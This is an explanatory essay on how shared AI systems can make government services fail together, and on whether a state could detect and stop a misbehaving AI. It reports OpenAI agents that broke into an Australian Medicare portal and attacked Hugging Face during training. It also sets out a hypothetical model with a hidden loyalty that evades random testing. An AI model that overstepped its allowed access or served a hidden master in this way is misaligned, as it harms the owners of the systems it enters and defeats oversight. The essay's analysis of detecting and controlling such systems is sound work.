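Offices that depend on the same system share its faults. If one model scores claims for 100 benefits offices, a fault in it can affect claimants across the whole country on the same morning. If one model controls 500 robot soldiers, they all obey or all refuse. A shared failure can do more harm than many scattered faults, even if the shared system breaks down less often. Using several AI models only partly reduces this risk, because different models often make the same mistakes.

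### A hundred offices

Suppose Tarvia has 100 benefits offices, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault in any year. If they use separate systems that fail independently, an average of 5 offices fail each year. The standard deviation is about 2.2, so most years have between 3 and 7 failures. The chance of more than 15 failures in one year is below one in ten thousand.

Now suppose all 100 offices use one system, which also has a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault each year. The average is still 5 failures a year, but in 19 years out of 20 no office fails, and in the remaining year all 100 do.

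A formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, covers both cases and everything in between:

Var(*X*) = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *X* is the number of offices that fail in a year, *n* is the number of offices, and *p* is each office's chance of failing. The correlation *ρ* between any two offices' failures is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the offices always fail together. With 100 offices and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the variance of *X* is *np*(1 − *p*) = 4.75 when *ρ* is 0 and a hundred times larger when *ρ* is 1, which raises the standard deviation from 2.2 to 21.8.

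Most real offices are somewhere in between. They may buy different software but look people up in the same population register. If *ρ* is 0.2, the part in square brackets is 20.8, the variance is 98.8 and the standard deviation is 9.9. Even this modest correlation makes the spread more than four times as wide as it would be if the offices were independent. A *ρ* of 0.2 could arise, for example, if the offices all worked or all failed together in a random fifth of years and were independent in the rest. All 100 would then fail in about 1 per cent of years (0.2 × 0.05).

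### When greater accuracy is enough

If harm is proportional to the number of offices that fail, a more accurate shared system is better. With a 1 per cent fault rate, it would cause an average of one office failure a year instead of five.

But harm often grows faster than the number of failures. When one office fails, claimants can go to the next town and other offices can lend staff, but neither is possible when all 100 fail. As a simple model, suppose harm equals the square of the number of offices that fail, so that 1 failure does 1 unit of harm, 10 do 100 and 100 do 10,000. For the independent offices, the expected harm is then the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its average, which is 4.75 + 25 = 29.75.

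| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Chance that all 100 fail | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, 5% fault rate | 5 | 2.2 | Practically zero | 29.75 |
| Partly linked systems (*ρ* = 0.2), 5% fault rate | 5 | 9.9 | About 1% in the pattern above | 123.8 |
| One shared system, 5% fault rate | 5 | 21.8 | 5% | 500 |
| One shared system, 1% fault rate | 1 | 9.9 | 1% | 100 |

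The shared system with a 1 per cent fault rate fails a fifth as often as each separate one, yet its expected harm is more than three times as high. To match the separate offices, it would need a fault rate of about 0.3 per cent, or one fault in 336 years. Ten years without a serious fault would not confirm such a low rate, because a system with a 1 per cent fault rate would also have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

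Squaring is only an assumption, and it is too pessimistic for some services. If every passport office closes for a day, most people get their passports a day later. The shared system's greater accuracy is also more likely to justify the risk if staff can repair the system within hours, or if the separate offices were never really independent. A hundred offices that apply the same unlawful rule will all make the same mistake, whatever software they use.

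### What the other offices reveal

Separate offices also make faults easier to find. Suppose each office handles 1,000 claims a month and normally refuses about 10 per cent of them. The monthly figure will usually vary by chance between 8 and 12 per cent. If one office installs faulty software and starts refusing 16 per cent, an auditor who compares the offices will see the difference at once and can ask what changed there.

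If all 100 offices use the faulty software, they all refuse about 16 per cent, and none of them stands out. The auditor can still compare this year with last year, but a recession or a new law might also explain the rise in refusals, and she has no office with the old software to check against.

Comparing offices only helps if somebody does it, and some differences have good reasons, since a mining town and a university town have different claimants. But an unexplained difference gives an auditor a place to start investigating, and a shared system removes such differences.

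### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions even if the algorithm never breaks down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a mathematical model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates imperfectly, using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm available to both firms. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked person still available. The recruiters make separate errors, but firms that use the algorithm get identical rankings.

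Suppose the algorithm ranks Ana first, Ben second and Carla third. The first firm to choose hires Ana. If its rival uses the same ranking, it must take Ben. If the rival asks its own recruiter instead, she might rank Carla first. Under the model's conditions, when two equally accurate and independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on one is better on average than the second choice on the other. The rival can therefore do better on average by using its own recruiter, even if the algorithm is slightly more accurate.

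Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem also assumes that a firm does better when its competitor chooses less accurately, because that leaves better candidates available. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever its rival did. The two firms together would hire better people if both used recruiters, but neither gains by giving up the algorithm alone.

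The theorem covers only two firms, and the losses in the examples are small. In one example with three candidates, the total value of the people hired was about 4 per cent lower when both firms used the algorithm. In a computed example with three firms, the average value per firm fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, sharing it improves hiring. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under another it can help.

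*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the possible loss in a similar hiring market, and concludes that a shared algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. So the everyday loss from sharing an algorithm is probably modest in many cases, and the stronger reason to worry is a rare fault that affects everyone. But Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that small everyday losses are hard to notice, because no sudden breakdown draws attention to them.

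### Do different models make different mistakes?

A government might try to avoid shared failures by giving its offices models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are. It used two public collections of multiple-choice test results and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| | First collection | Second collection |
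|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Pairs gave the same wrong answer | 60% of the time | 42% of the time |
| Expected if models picked a wrong answer at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after accounting for company and design. Buying the best model from each of three companies may therefore give a government less variety than it expects.

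These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't mean that two models fail together 60 per cent of the time. Better models also get fewer questions wrong. Random guessing is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably share many of the same mistakes. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from assessing a benefit claim.

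*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found a similar result in a setting closer to government. The models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Some of that gap may reflect weaker models outvoting stronger ones. Still, a ministry that followed the majority would have done worse than one that knew which model was best and used it.

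Models that make similar errors are also worse at checking each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. If Tarvia's audit office had used a similar model to check the benefits system, it might have approved the same wrongful refusals.

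The same researchers simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even when 20 employers used randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have got none (0.75 to the twentieth power). Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job. In a related simulation, employers hired the best people when they all used the latest models, which were more alike but also more accurate. So accuracy can matter more than variety in ordinary conditions, and the main argument for variety is that it helps in unusual conditions.

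### Ready for the expected fire

Improving a system for ordinary conditions can make it fragile. Carlson and Doyle explain why in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, using a simple model of a forest. Trees grow on a square grid, and a spark lands on one of the squares. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The owner wants as many trees as possible to survive, so she plants densely and leaves lines of empty squares as firebreaks. She knows where sparks usually land and puts most of her firebreaks there.

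This works very well for the sparks she expects. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, one such design kept more than 90 per cent of the grid covered in living trees after an average fire. A forest planted at random can't get close to that, because at high densities nearly all the trees connect and burn together. But the owner has left large unbroken stands of trees where sparks are rare, and if sparks start landing there, the fires are huge. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through.

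A smaller example shows the trade-off. Suppose a forest has a northern and a southern half of 100 hectares each, and 90 per cent of fires start in the north. The owner can afford enough firebreaks to divide the forest into eight blocks, and each fire burns the whole block where it starts. The best plan is six blocks in the north and two in the south.

| Plan | Average loss if 90% of fires start in the north | Average loss if 90% start in the south |
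|---|---|---|
| Six northern blocks, two southern | 20 hectares | 47 hectares |
| Four blocks in each half | 25 hectares | 25 hectares |

The even plan looks wasteful as long as the fires behave as expected. But it loses fewer trees on average if the chance that the pattern reverses is more than about 19 per cent.

Carlson and Doyle stress that their model isn't a realistic picture of any particular system and has little to do with managing actual forests. But they see similar behaviour in power grids, computer networks and living things, and *Complexity and robustness* (2002) describes strength against expected shocks as inevitably intertwined with fragility to others. The pattern resembles Tarvia's grain reserve, which handled ordinary harvests more cheaply than before but had no defence against depots that stopped reporting.

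But this kind of fragility is partly a choice. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers can protect against design flaws by accepting a lower yield. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman and Girvan, 2002) proposes designing the forest to avoid total ruin instead of maximising average yield, and finds that this makes it more robust.

The number of people designing the forest also matters. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided the same model among several owners, each looking after their own plot. As the number of owners grew, the firebreaks followed the usual pattern of sparks less closely, and the forest became more uniform. It stayed surprisingly robust, partly because neighbours ended up cooperating without planning to. With an intermediate number of owners, the forest could cope well with the usual sparks without being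 very fragile when the pattern changed. This gives some theoretical support for keeping decisions in several hands, though ministries, unlike the forest owners, don't bear the losses when they get a decision wrong.

### The fire in Daejeon

In September 2025, many of South Korea's government systems failed at once without any AI fault. On the evening of 26 September, a fire broke out during work on lithium-ion batteries at a state data centre in Daejeon that housed 647 government systems. The fire knocked out 96 of them directly, and the authorities shut down hundreds more to prevent further damage, according to Red Hot Cyber's *A single data center on fire, an entire country in digital blackout* (2025).

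A fire at a South Korean government data centre disrupted the postal service, emergency calls and public warnings, as Lee (2025) reports in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*. These systems failed together because they were in the same building. They did very different jobs, so a software bug would have been unlikely to break them all. The fire also destroyed an online drive where central government officials kept their work. The drive had no backup, and Lee puts the number of officials who lost files at about 750,000, though other reports gave a much lower figure.

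Only 28 of the 647 systems, or 4.3 per cent, had a backup server ready to take over, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). None of the 96 destroyed systems had one. Going without backup servers would have seemed to save money in years when nothing failed.

Recovery was slow:

| Date | Systems working again |
|---|---|
| 29 September | 62 of 647 |
| 8 October | 167 of 647 |
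| 23 October | 450 of 709, after officials revised the total |

The first figure comes from SCMP's *South Korea faces digital firestorm after data centre blaze*, the second from Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025), and the third from w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). Nearly four weeks after the fire, more than a third of the affected services were still down.

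One part of the government had a working fallback. Foreign visitors could not enter their Korean address in the online arrival form, so immigration officers checked the addresses and typed them in at the border, according to *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025) from South Korea's Ministry of Justice. They could do this because the task was simple and they were still there. If the ministry had replaced them with automatic gates, it would have had to find other people to do it.

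The fire is good evidence that a modern democracy can concentrate hundreds of public services in one place without proper backups. It is weaker evidence about faults in AI models, which may be harder to spot. Everyone could see that the Korean systems had stopped, but a model that miscounts grain keeps producing figures, and officials keep acting on them.

### Markets that sell together

Financial markets show how separate programs can fail together. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm had started a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the trading volume and ignored the price.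 High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold even faster.

The companies used separate programs that reacted to the same market and to each other. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall in futures prices. The crash happened long before today's AI, and economists still disagree about how much of it was caused by one large sale.

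Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, thinks AI could make such episodes worse. In his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most financial firms are likely to use the same few models and data suppliers, so they would see the same danger and sell at the same time. He gives an older example from August 2007, when funds with the same strategies all sold together.

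Suppose ten banks hold the same bond, and each bank that sells lowers the bond's price by 1 percentage point. Bad news then cuts the price by 3 per cent. If the first bank sells after a fall of 3 per cent, the second after 5, the third after 7 and so on, the first bank's sale brings the total fall to 4 per cent, which is too small to make the second sell. If all ten use the same model and it triggers a sale after a fall of 3 per cent, they all sell and the price falls by 13 per cent in total. If the shared model triggers a sale only after a fall of 4 per cent, no bank sells and the price falls by 3 per cent.

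A shared model can calm a market as well as crash it. Danielsson notes that AI that holds its assets during a shock stabilises the market, and it may even buy more. But a small difference in one model can determine whether markets everywhere calm down or crash. He expects AI to have learned least about crises, because they are rare, and people may trust it most after years of good results in calm markets.

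He also expects crises to move faster, in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. The bank that sells first gets the best price. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. AI would let every bank try to sell first. A central bank that needs a weekend to arrange a rescue may act too late, and a bank's AI has more reason to sell if it predicts that help won't come in time.

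Stopping the machines may also be harder than it was in 2010. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) argues that authorities can suspend trading but can't simply turn off AI systems that banks need to function, because shutting them down might cause more disruption than the fault.

Bank of England officials have similar concerns. In June 2026, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI trading agents could make markets more volatile if they reacted in unison, and that they might need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, the committee that monitors Britain's financial stability examined how agents at different firms might respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). One of its members, Jonathan Hall, warned that agents might also collude (Jakubowski,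 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). None of these warnings identifies a crash that modern AI agents have already caused.

### What economic policymakers delegate now

So far, banks seem to have delegated more to AI than their supervisors have. Danielsson writes that the departments managing banks' cash and short-term funding are already among the largest users of AI in banking. He argues that in a crisis, an AI system would therefore decide whether and how quickly a bank sells its assets. Heavy use alone does not show this, since a bank may use AI for forecasts and leave the final decision to a person.

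By his account, people still do most of the supervision. Officials read reports, inspect banks and talk to their managers, although AI now writes some of those reports. Private AI systems can search for ways to satisfy the rules while taking more risk, and officials have to look for the hidden risk by hand. There is no good public evidence that a central bank lets AI set interest rates or decide which banks to rescue. Tarvia, which let a single model manage its grain reserve, goes well beyond anything known in real economic policy.

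Financial authorities have reasons to catch up with banks in using AI, but doing so could spread the same problem to them. Danielsson thinks that few authorities can build leading models themselves, so most that adopt AI will use the same models as the banks. The Bank of Korea is an exception because it runs its own platform on a Korean model. A supervisor is supposed to notice risks that no single bank can see. If its model shares the blind spot of the banks' models, the supervisor will miss the same risks and may take everyone's agreement as evidence that the system is safe.

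Relying on slow human supervision is also risky, because officials who read reports by hand may miss a danger that software would have found in an afternoon. A supervisor could use AI to search its records and still keep staff who can question the results. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in September 2026 that the challenge is to ensure society "retains the capacity to govern" these systems as they become more capable, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*.

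## Could a government notice and stop an AI system that misbehaved?

A government could probably stop an AI system that crashed, as long as enough people could still do its work. A system that kept running while making slightly wrong or secretly disloyal decisions would be much harder to catch. Even a democracy with working security agencies can be slow to discover misbehaviour. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it from OpenAI 84 days later.

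### Five steps to recovery

To recover from a fault in an AI system, a government has to get through five steps:

1. Somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. Investigators trace the problem to the system and find its cause.
3. Somebody with the authority to stop the system decides to do so.
4. Staff run the service without it.
5. The government finds the people it harmed and puts things right.

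Surveillance, persuasion and delegation can each remove something a government needs along the way.

| Step | Surveillance can remove | Persuasion can remove | Delegation can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | People willing to complain | Public suspicion that anything is wrong | Staff who see individual cases |
| Find the cause | Officials' honest accounts of what happened | Public doubt about the official explanation | Staff who know how the figures should look |
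| Gain authority to stop the system | Judges and rivals who dare to object | Votes and pressure for a shutdown | Auditors who don't depend on the system's operator |
| Run the service without it | Skilled staff whom the government considers disloyal | Support for paying staff who seem idle | The staff, paper records and skills themselves |
| Repair the harm | Victims willing to come forward | Sympathy for the victims | Files that show who lost what, and why |

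If a Tarvian minister had begun to doubt the grain figures in October, she would have asked the agency that runs the AI systems. That agency has absorbed the audit office, so the auditors would have had to report a mistake by their own employer. If citizens had asked the assistant app why the shops were empty, it would have blamed hoarders, even without instructions to lie, because it used the same national total and had no better explanation. A judge could have ordered the agency to switch the system off, but she would have known that the agency could read her messages.

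Repair is difficult because linked systems copy one another's mistakes. If the benefits system wrongly labels a family as fraudulent, the police system and the family's bank may copy the label. Correcting the benefits record would still leave the other two records wrong, and the family may not know that either exists.

The same tools could also speed up recovery. A system that stores the data behind every decision gives investigators a better record than a caseworker's memory. Software can search that record far faster than people and help to correct many cases at once, as with Australia's unlawful welfare debts. But this only helps if somebody outside the agency can see the records and is free to say what is in them.

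### Faults that look like normal operation

How quickly a government notices a fault depends partly on the kind of fault. If Tarvia's benefits system crashes and stops all payments, claimants will be queuing outside the offices within hours. Nobody will have to prove that something is wrong, and ministers will be under pressure to act even if they control the press. A crash can still take a long time to repair, as South Korea found after its data centre fire.

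A small bias attracts much less attention. Suppose the system handles 12,000 claims a day and wrongly refuses 1 in every 200 because it misreads a certain kind of rental contract. It then wrongly refuses 60 people a day, or 15,000 in a year of 250 working days. An auditor who rechecks 100 random claims a month has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one of these refusals that month (1 − 0.995^100). If she sees one, she may well treat it as an ordinary mistake. The people refused don't know about each other, and each may assume the rules have changed.

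Software in daily use can become less accurate without its users noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on a model that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent test found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would assign the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Its risk estimates had also become less accurate, and routine use had not revealed this. A doctor can recognise an absurd warning about her own patient, but somebody has to compare thousands of warnings with what happened to the patients to notice that they are poor on average.

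A hidden loyalty would be even harder to find, because the system would behave properly until the person it secretly served needed it. Suppose somebody has trained the system to obey the law except when one official gives an order, and that such orders make up one in a million of its cases. A tester who tries 10,000 random cases has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the exception. For a 95 per cent chance, she would need about 3 million tests. But if she suspected that the sender's name mattered, she could give the same order under 50 different names and might find the exception in an afternoon. So testers need to be free to ask who might want to control the system, which could be difficult if they suspect their own minister.

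This example is hypothetical, and no government is known to have discovered such a loyalty in a system it was using. That is only weak reassurance, since a successful loyalty of this kind would leave no sign. If the official the system served also had the authority to switch it off, the loyalty would block the third step as well as the first.

### Delay and discovery in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long it can take to discover that an AI system has misbehaved. Both involved agents that OpenAI was training or testing, rather than systems running a government.

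#### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It retrieved public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament show how the delay unfolded. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

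| Event | Date | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 84 |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September | 85 |
| The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 89 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | About 19 September | 93 |

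It was already early on 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, so the real delays were about a day shorter.

About nine-tenths of the delay came before the government knew anything. OpenAI found the incident only when it went back through billions of test and training runs, and then waited about another month before notifying the government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had first wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. The law didn't require that email, and both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notifying was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator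 after OpenAI breach*.

OpenAI's email went to an address for tips from the public, which Services Australia's security team checked once a day. No one read it for nearly 36 hours. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose jobs include dealing with such incidents, did not hear of it for nine days, and neither did the prime minister's office. No one inside the government seems to have been hiding anything. A warning can take a week to reach the top of an organisation, especially when junior staff first have to check that it is true.

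Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that in November the government published a rapid review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. There may be good security reasons for withholding the findings, but without them outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address the cause.

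#### The Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, says that the company found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

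OpenAI afterwards paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in August. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the attack led the company to review its earlier training incidents, and that it found the Australian breaches during this review. Without the attack, the breaches might have remained unknown for much longer.

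#### From a website to a ministry

A ministry that ran its own AI system would have some advantages over Services Australia. It would know that the system existed, could keep records of everything it did, and would hear from people who missed a payment. Nobody lost money in the Medicare case, so nobody complained. That makes the breach more like a small bias or a hidden loyalty than a crash, so the delay is a better guide to those faults than to crashes.

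The ministry might also depend on its supplier to find faults, as Australia depended on OpenAI. In October, OpenAI was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 specialised chips, which cost more than $500,000 a day. Few ministries could pay for such a search, and none could do one if it had kept no records or the supplier refused to share them. A supplier that expects to lose a contract also has a reason to take longer checking its facts.

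Discovery can be faster, though. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounded if they used the internet in ways they weren't supposed to. This allowed the company to tell the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The improvement from 84 days to two suggests that the earlier delay was largely because nobody was looking. But by then OpenAI knew what to look for, and it is easier to define a fault when an agent contacts a forbidden website than when it gets a benefits decision slightly wrong.

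### Do people lose their skills when AI helps them?

Even if a government notices a fault and decides to stop the AI system, somebody still has to do the work the system was doing. The best evidence on whether people keep their skills after AI takes over their work comes from medicine.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The trial randomly assigned examinations, by date, to be done with or without the software, so the doctors continued to do some without it.

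The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without its help in the three months afterwards. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma, a type of growth, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software arrived and 22.4 per cent afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

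The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, as before. They also found eight cancers afterwards, compared with six before, though these numbers are too small to mean much.

Several critics doubted that the software was to blame. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*). He also thought three months was very little time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

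In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation, which they called skill reallocation. A doctor who relies on the software to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń's team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials should follow.

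One such trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 7 were less experienced |
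| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013 across the three phases |
| When doctors worked without AI | On days between AI-assisted work | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as success | Finding any adenoma | Finding a growth of at least 5 mm |
| Success before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Success without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less watchful while they have the software and recover once it has gone. That would be fairly good news for a government, since its staff would be at their worst only when they first had to work without the AI. The trial also has weaknesses. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, and the trial lasted long enough for doctors to have improved for other reasons. Results also varied between doctors, with six finding growths less often at the end, five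 more often, and two about as often.

So it is uncertain whether, or how much, using AI makes skilled people worse at working without it. Sánchez reaches a similar conclusion about medicine as a whole, where the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weakly designed ones. None of these studies tested caseworkers, auditors or military planners.

The doctors in both studies also kept examining patients. A caseworker who has spent five years only approving recommendations gets much less practice, and a dismissed caseworker gets none. New recruits may never learn the work. A government can therefore lose the ability to do a job without AI even if AI does not harm the skills of the people who use it.

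### Why an off switch needs a fallback

A minister with the legal power to switch off an AI system will hesitate to use it if switching the system off would do more damage than the fault. Suppose a ministry once had 600 caseworkers, enough to process all 12,000 claims it receives each day, but dismissed 400 of them after an AI system took over the work. The system now develops a fault that wrongly refuses 5 per cent of claims, and the supplier needs 30 working days to repair it. Leaving the system on until then would mean 600 wrongful refusals a day, but switching it off would leave 8,000 claims a day unprocessed, because the remaining 200 caseworkers can handle only 4,000.

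| Minister's choice | Result after 30 working days |
|---|---|
| Leave the system on | 18,000 people wrongly refused |
| Switch it off with 200 caseworkers | 240,000 claims waiting |
| Switch it off with 200 caseworkers who now manage only 15 claims a day | 270,000 claims waiting |
| Switch it off with all 600 caseworkers | No backlog |

With 200 caseworkers, the minister will probably leave the system on. The 18,000 people affected are scattered and may not know the system made a mistake, whereas everyone will notice a queue of 240,000 claims and blame her. With 600 caseworkers she could switch it off that morning, although her legal power is the same in both cases. In this example, dismissing staff also does far more damage than letting their skills decline, which adds only 30,000 claims to the queue.

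The lack of a fallback weakens other people's authority too. A judge who finds the system unlawful may delay her order because the order would stop payments to families who have done nothing wrong. The supplier also knows that the ministry can't manage without the system, so it has less reason to hurry or to admit fault.

OpenAI could pause its training in August because no public service depended on the result. Australia permanently switched off the Medicare portal and moved the public data to another government website, according to 24 Orë's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare* (2026). That was also an easy choice, because almost any website can host statistics and a delay in publishing them harms few people. A government could not as easily replace a system that decides who gets benefits or which border movements the army should respond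 to.

A fallback can do less than the system it replaces. If two-thirds of Tarvia's claims were renewals, the ministry could repeat last month's payments automatically and ask its caseworkers to handle only the 4,000 new claims a day. Two hundred people working at the old speed could just manage that. But repeating last month's payments helps only if last month's decisions were right. If a small bias had affected decisions for two years before anyone noticed, the ministry would also be repeating the wrong ones, and it would need people who could identify them.

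## Would an AI-run state collapse easily or last?

The tools that could make a government fragile could also make it almost impossible to remove. If a government can use cameras to find every plotter, chatbots to win every election and machines to carry out every order, a failure in the grain reserve won't bring it down. So far, data on dictatorships only weakly support this fear. Even if it is justified, such a government can still make mistakes that nobody corrects.

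### Three meanings of collapse

Debates about whether a state is stable often merge three outcomes, which can happen separately.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| The ruler falls | Protests drove out Tunisia's president in 2011, but most ministries kept working |
| The state stops functioning | Syria's government lost control of much of the country after 2011, but Bashar al-Assad stayed in office until December 2024 |
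| The government survives while its people suffer an uncorrected error | About 30 million people starved in China's Great Leap Forward, but Mao Zedong ruled until he died in 1976 |

The fragility argument holds if a state fails to correct an error, even if its ruler stays in power. Mao's China was both durable and fragile, like Tarvia in its ninth year. The Chinese state could still collect grain and punish critics while the villages that grew the grain went hungry.

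Durability can even cause fragility, because a ruler who can't lose office has much less reason to look into complaints. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and ministers who know that this can happen have a reason to look into them.

### Why the worst dictatorships ended

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether dictatorship could become permanent. He writes about totalitarian governments, which try to remake how people think and behave, and leans towards the view that they were short-lived by accident rather than by nature. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and communist rule was secure even while millions starved.

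Caplan argues that new leaders ended totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms ran out of control. Senior officials had seen that people abroad were richer and happier, and some lost faith in their own system. A government could prevent this by cutting off contact with other countries, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A single world government, or a world made up entirely of totalitarian states, would not face this dilemma. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork.

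Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make such governments last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. The main danger came from doubters inside the party, who could rise to the top if they kept quiet. Technology that exposed them would do far more to keep a regime in power than more cameras would. AI might do this by reading officials' messages, but those messages would come from people who have spent their careers hiding what they think.

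He also thinks totalitarian governments are bad at foreseeing disasters, because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such governments can respond forcefully to a problem they take seriously, as Stalin did when he made nuclear weapons the country's first priority. This ability counts somewhat against the fragility argument. If Tarvia's ministers had learned of the famine in October instead of midwinter, they could have commandeered every lorry in the country.

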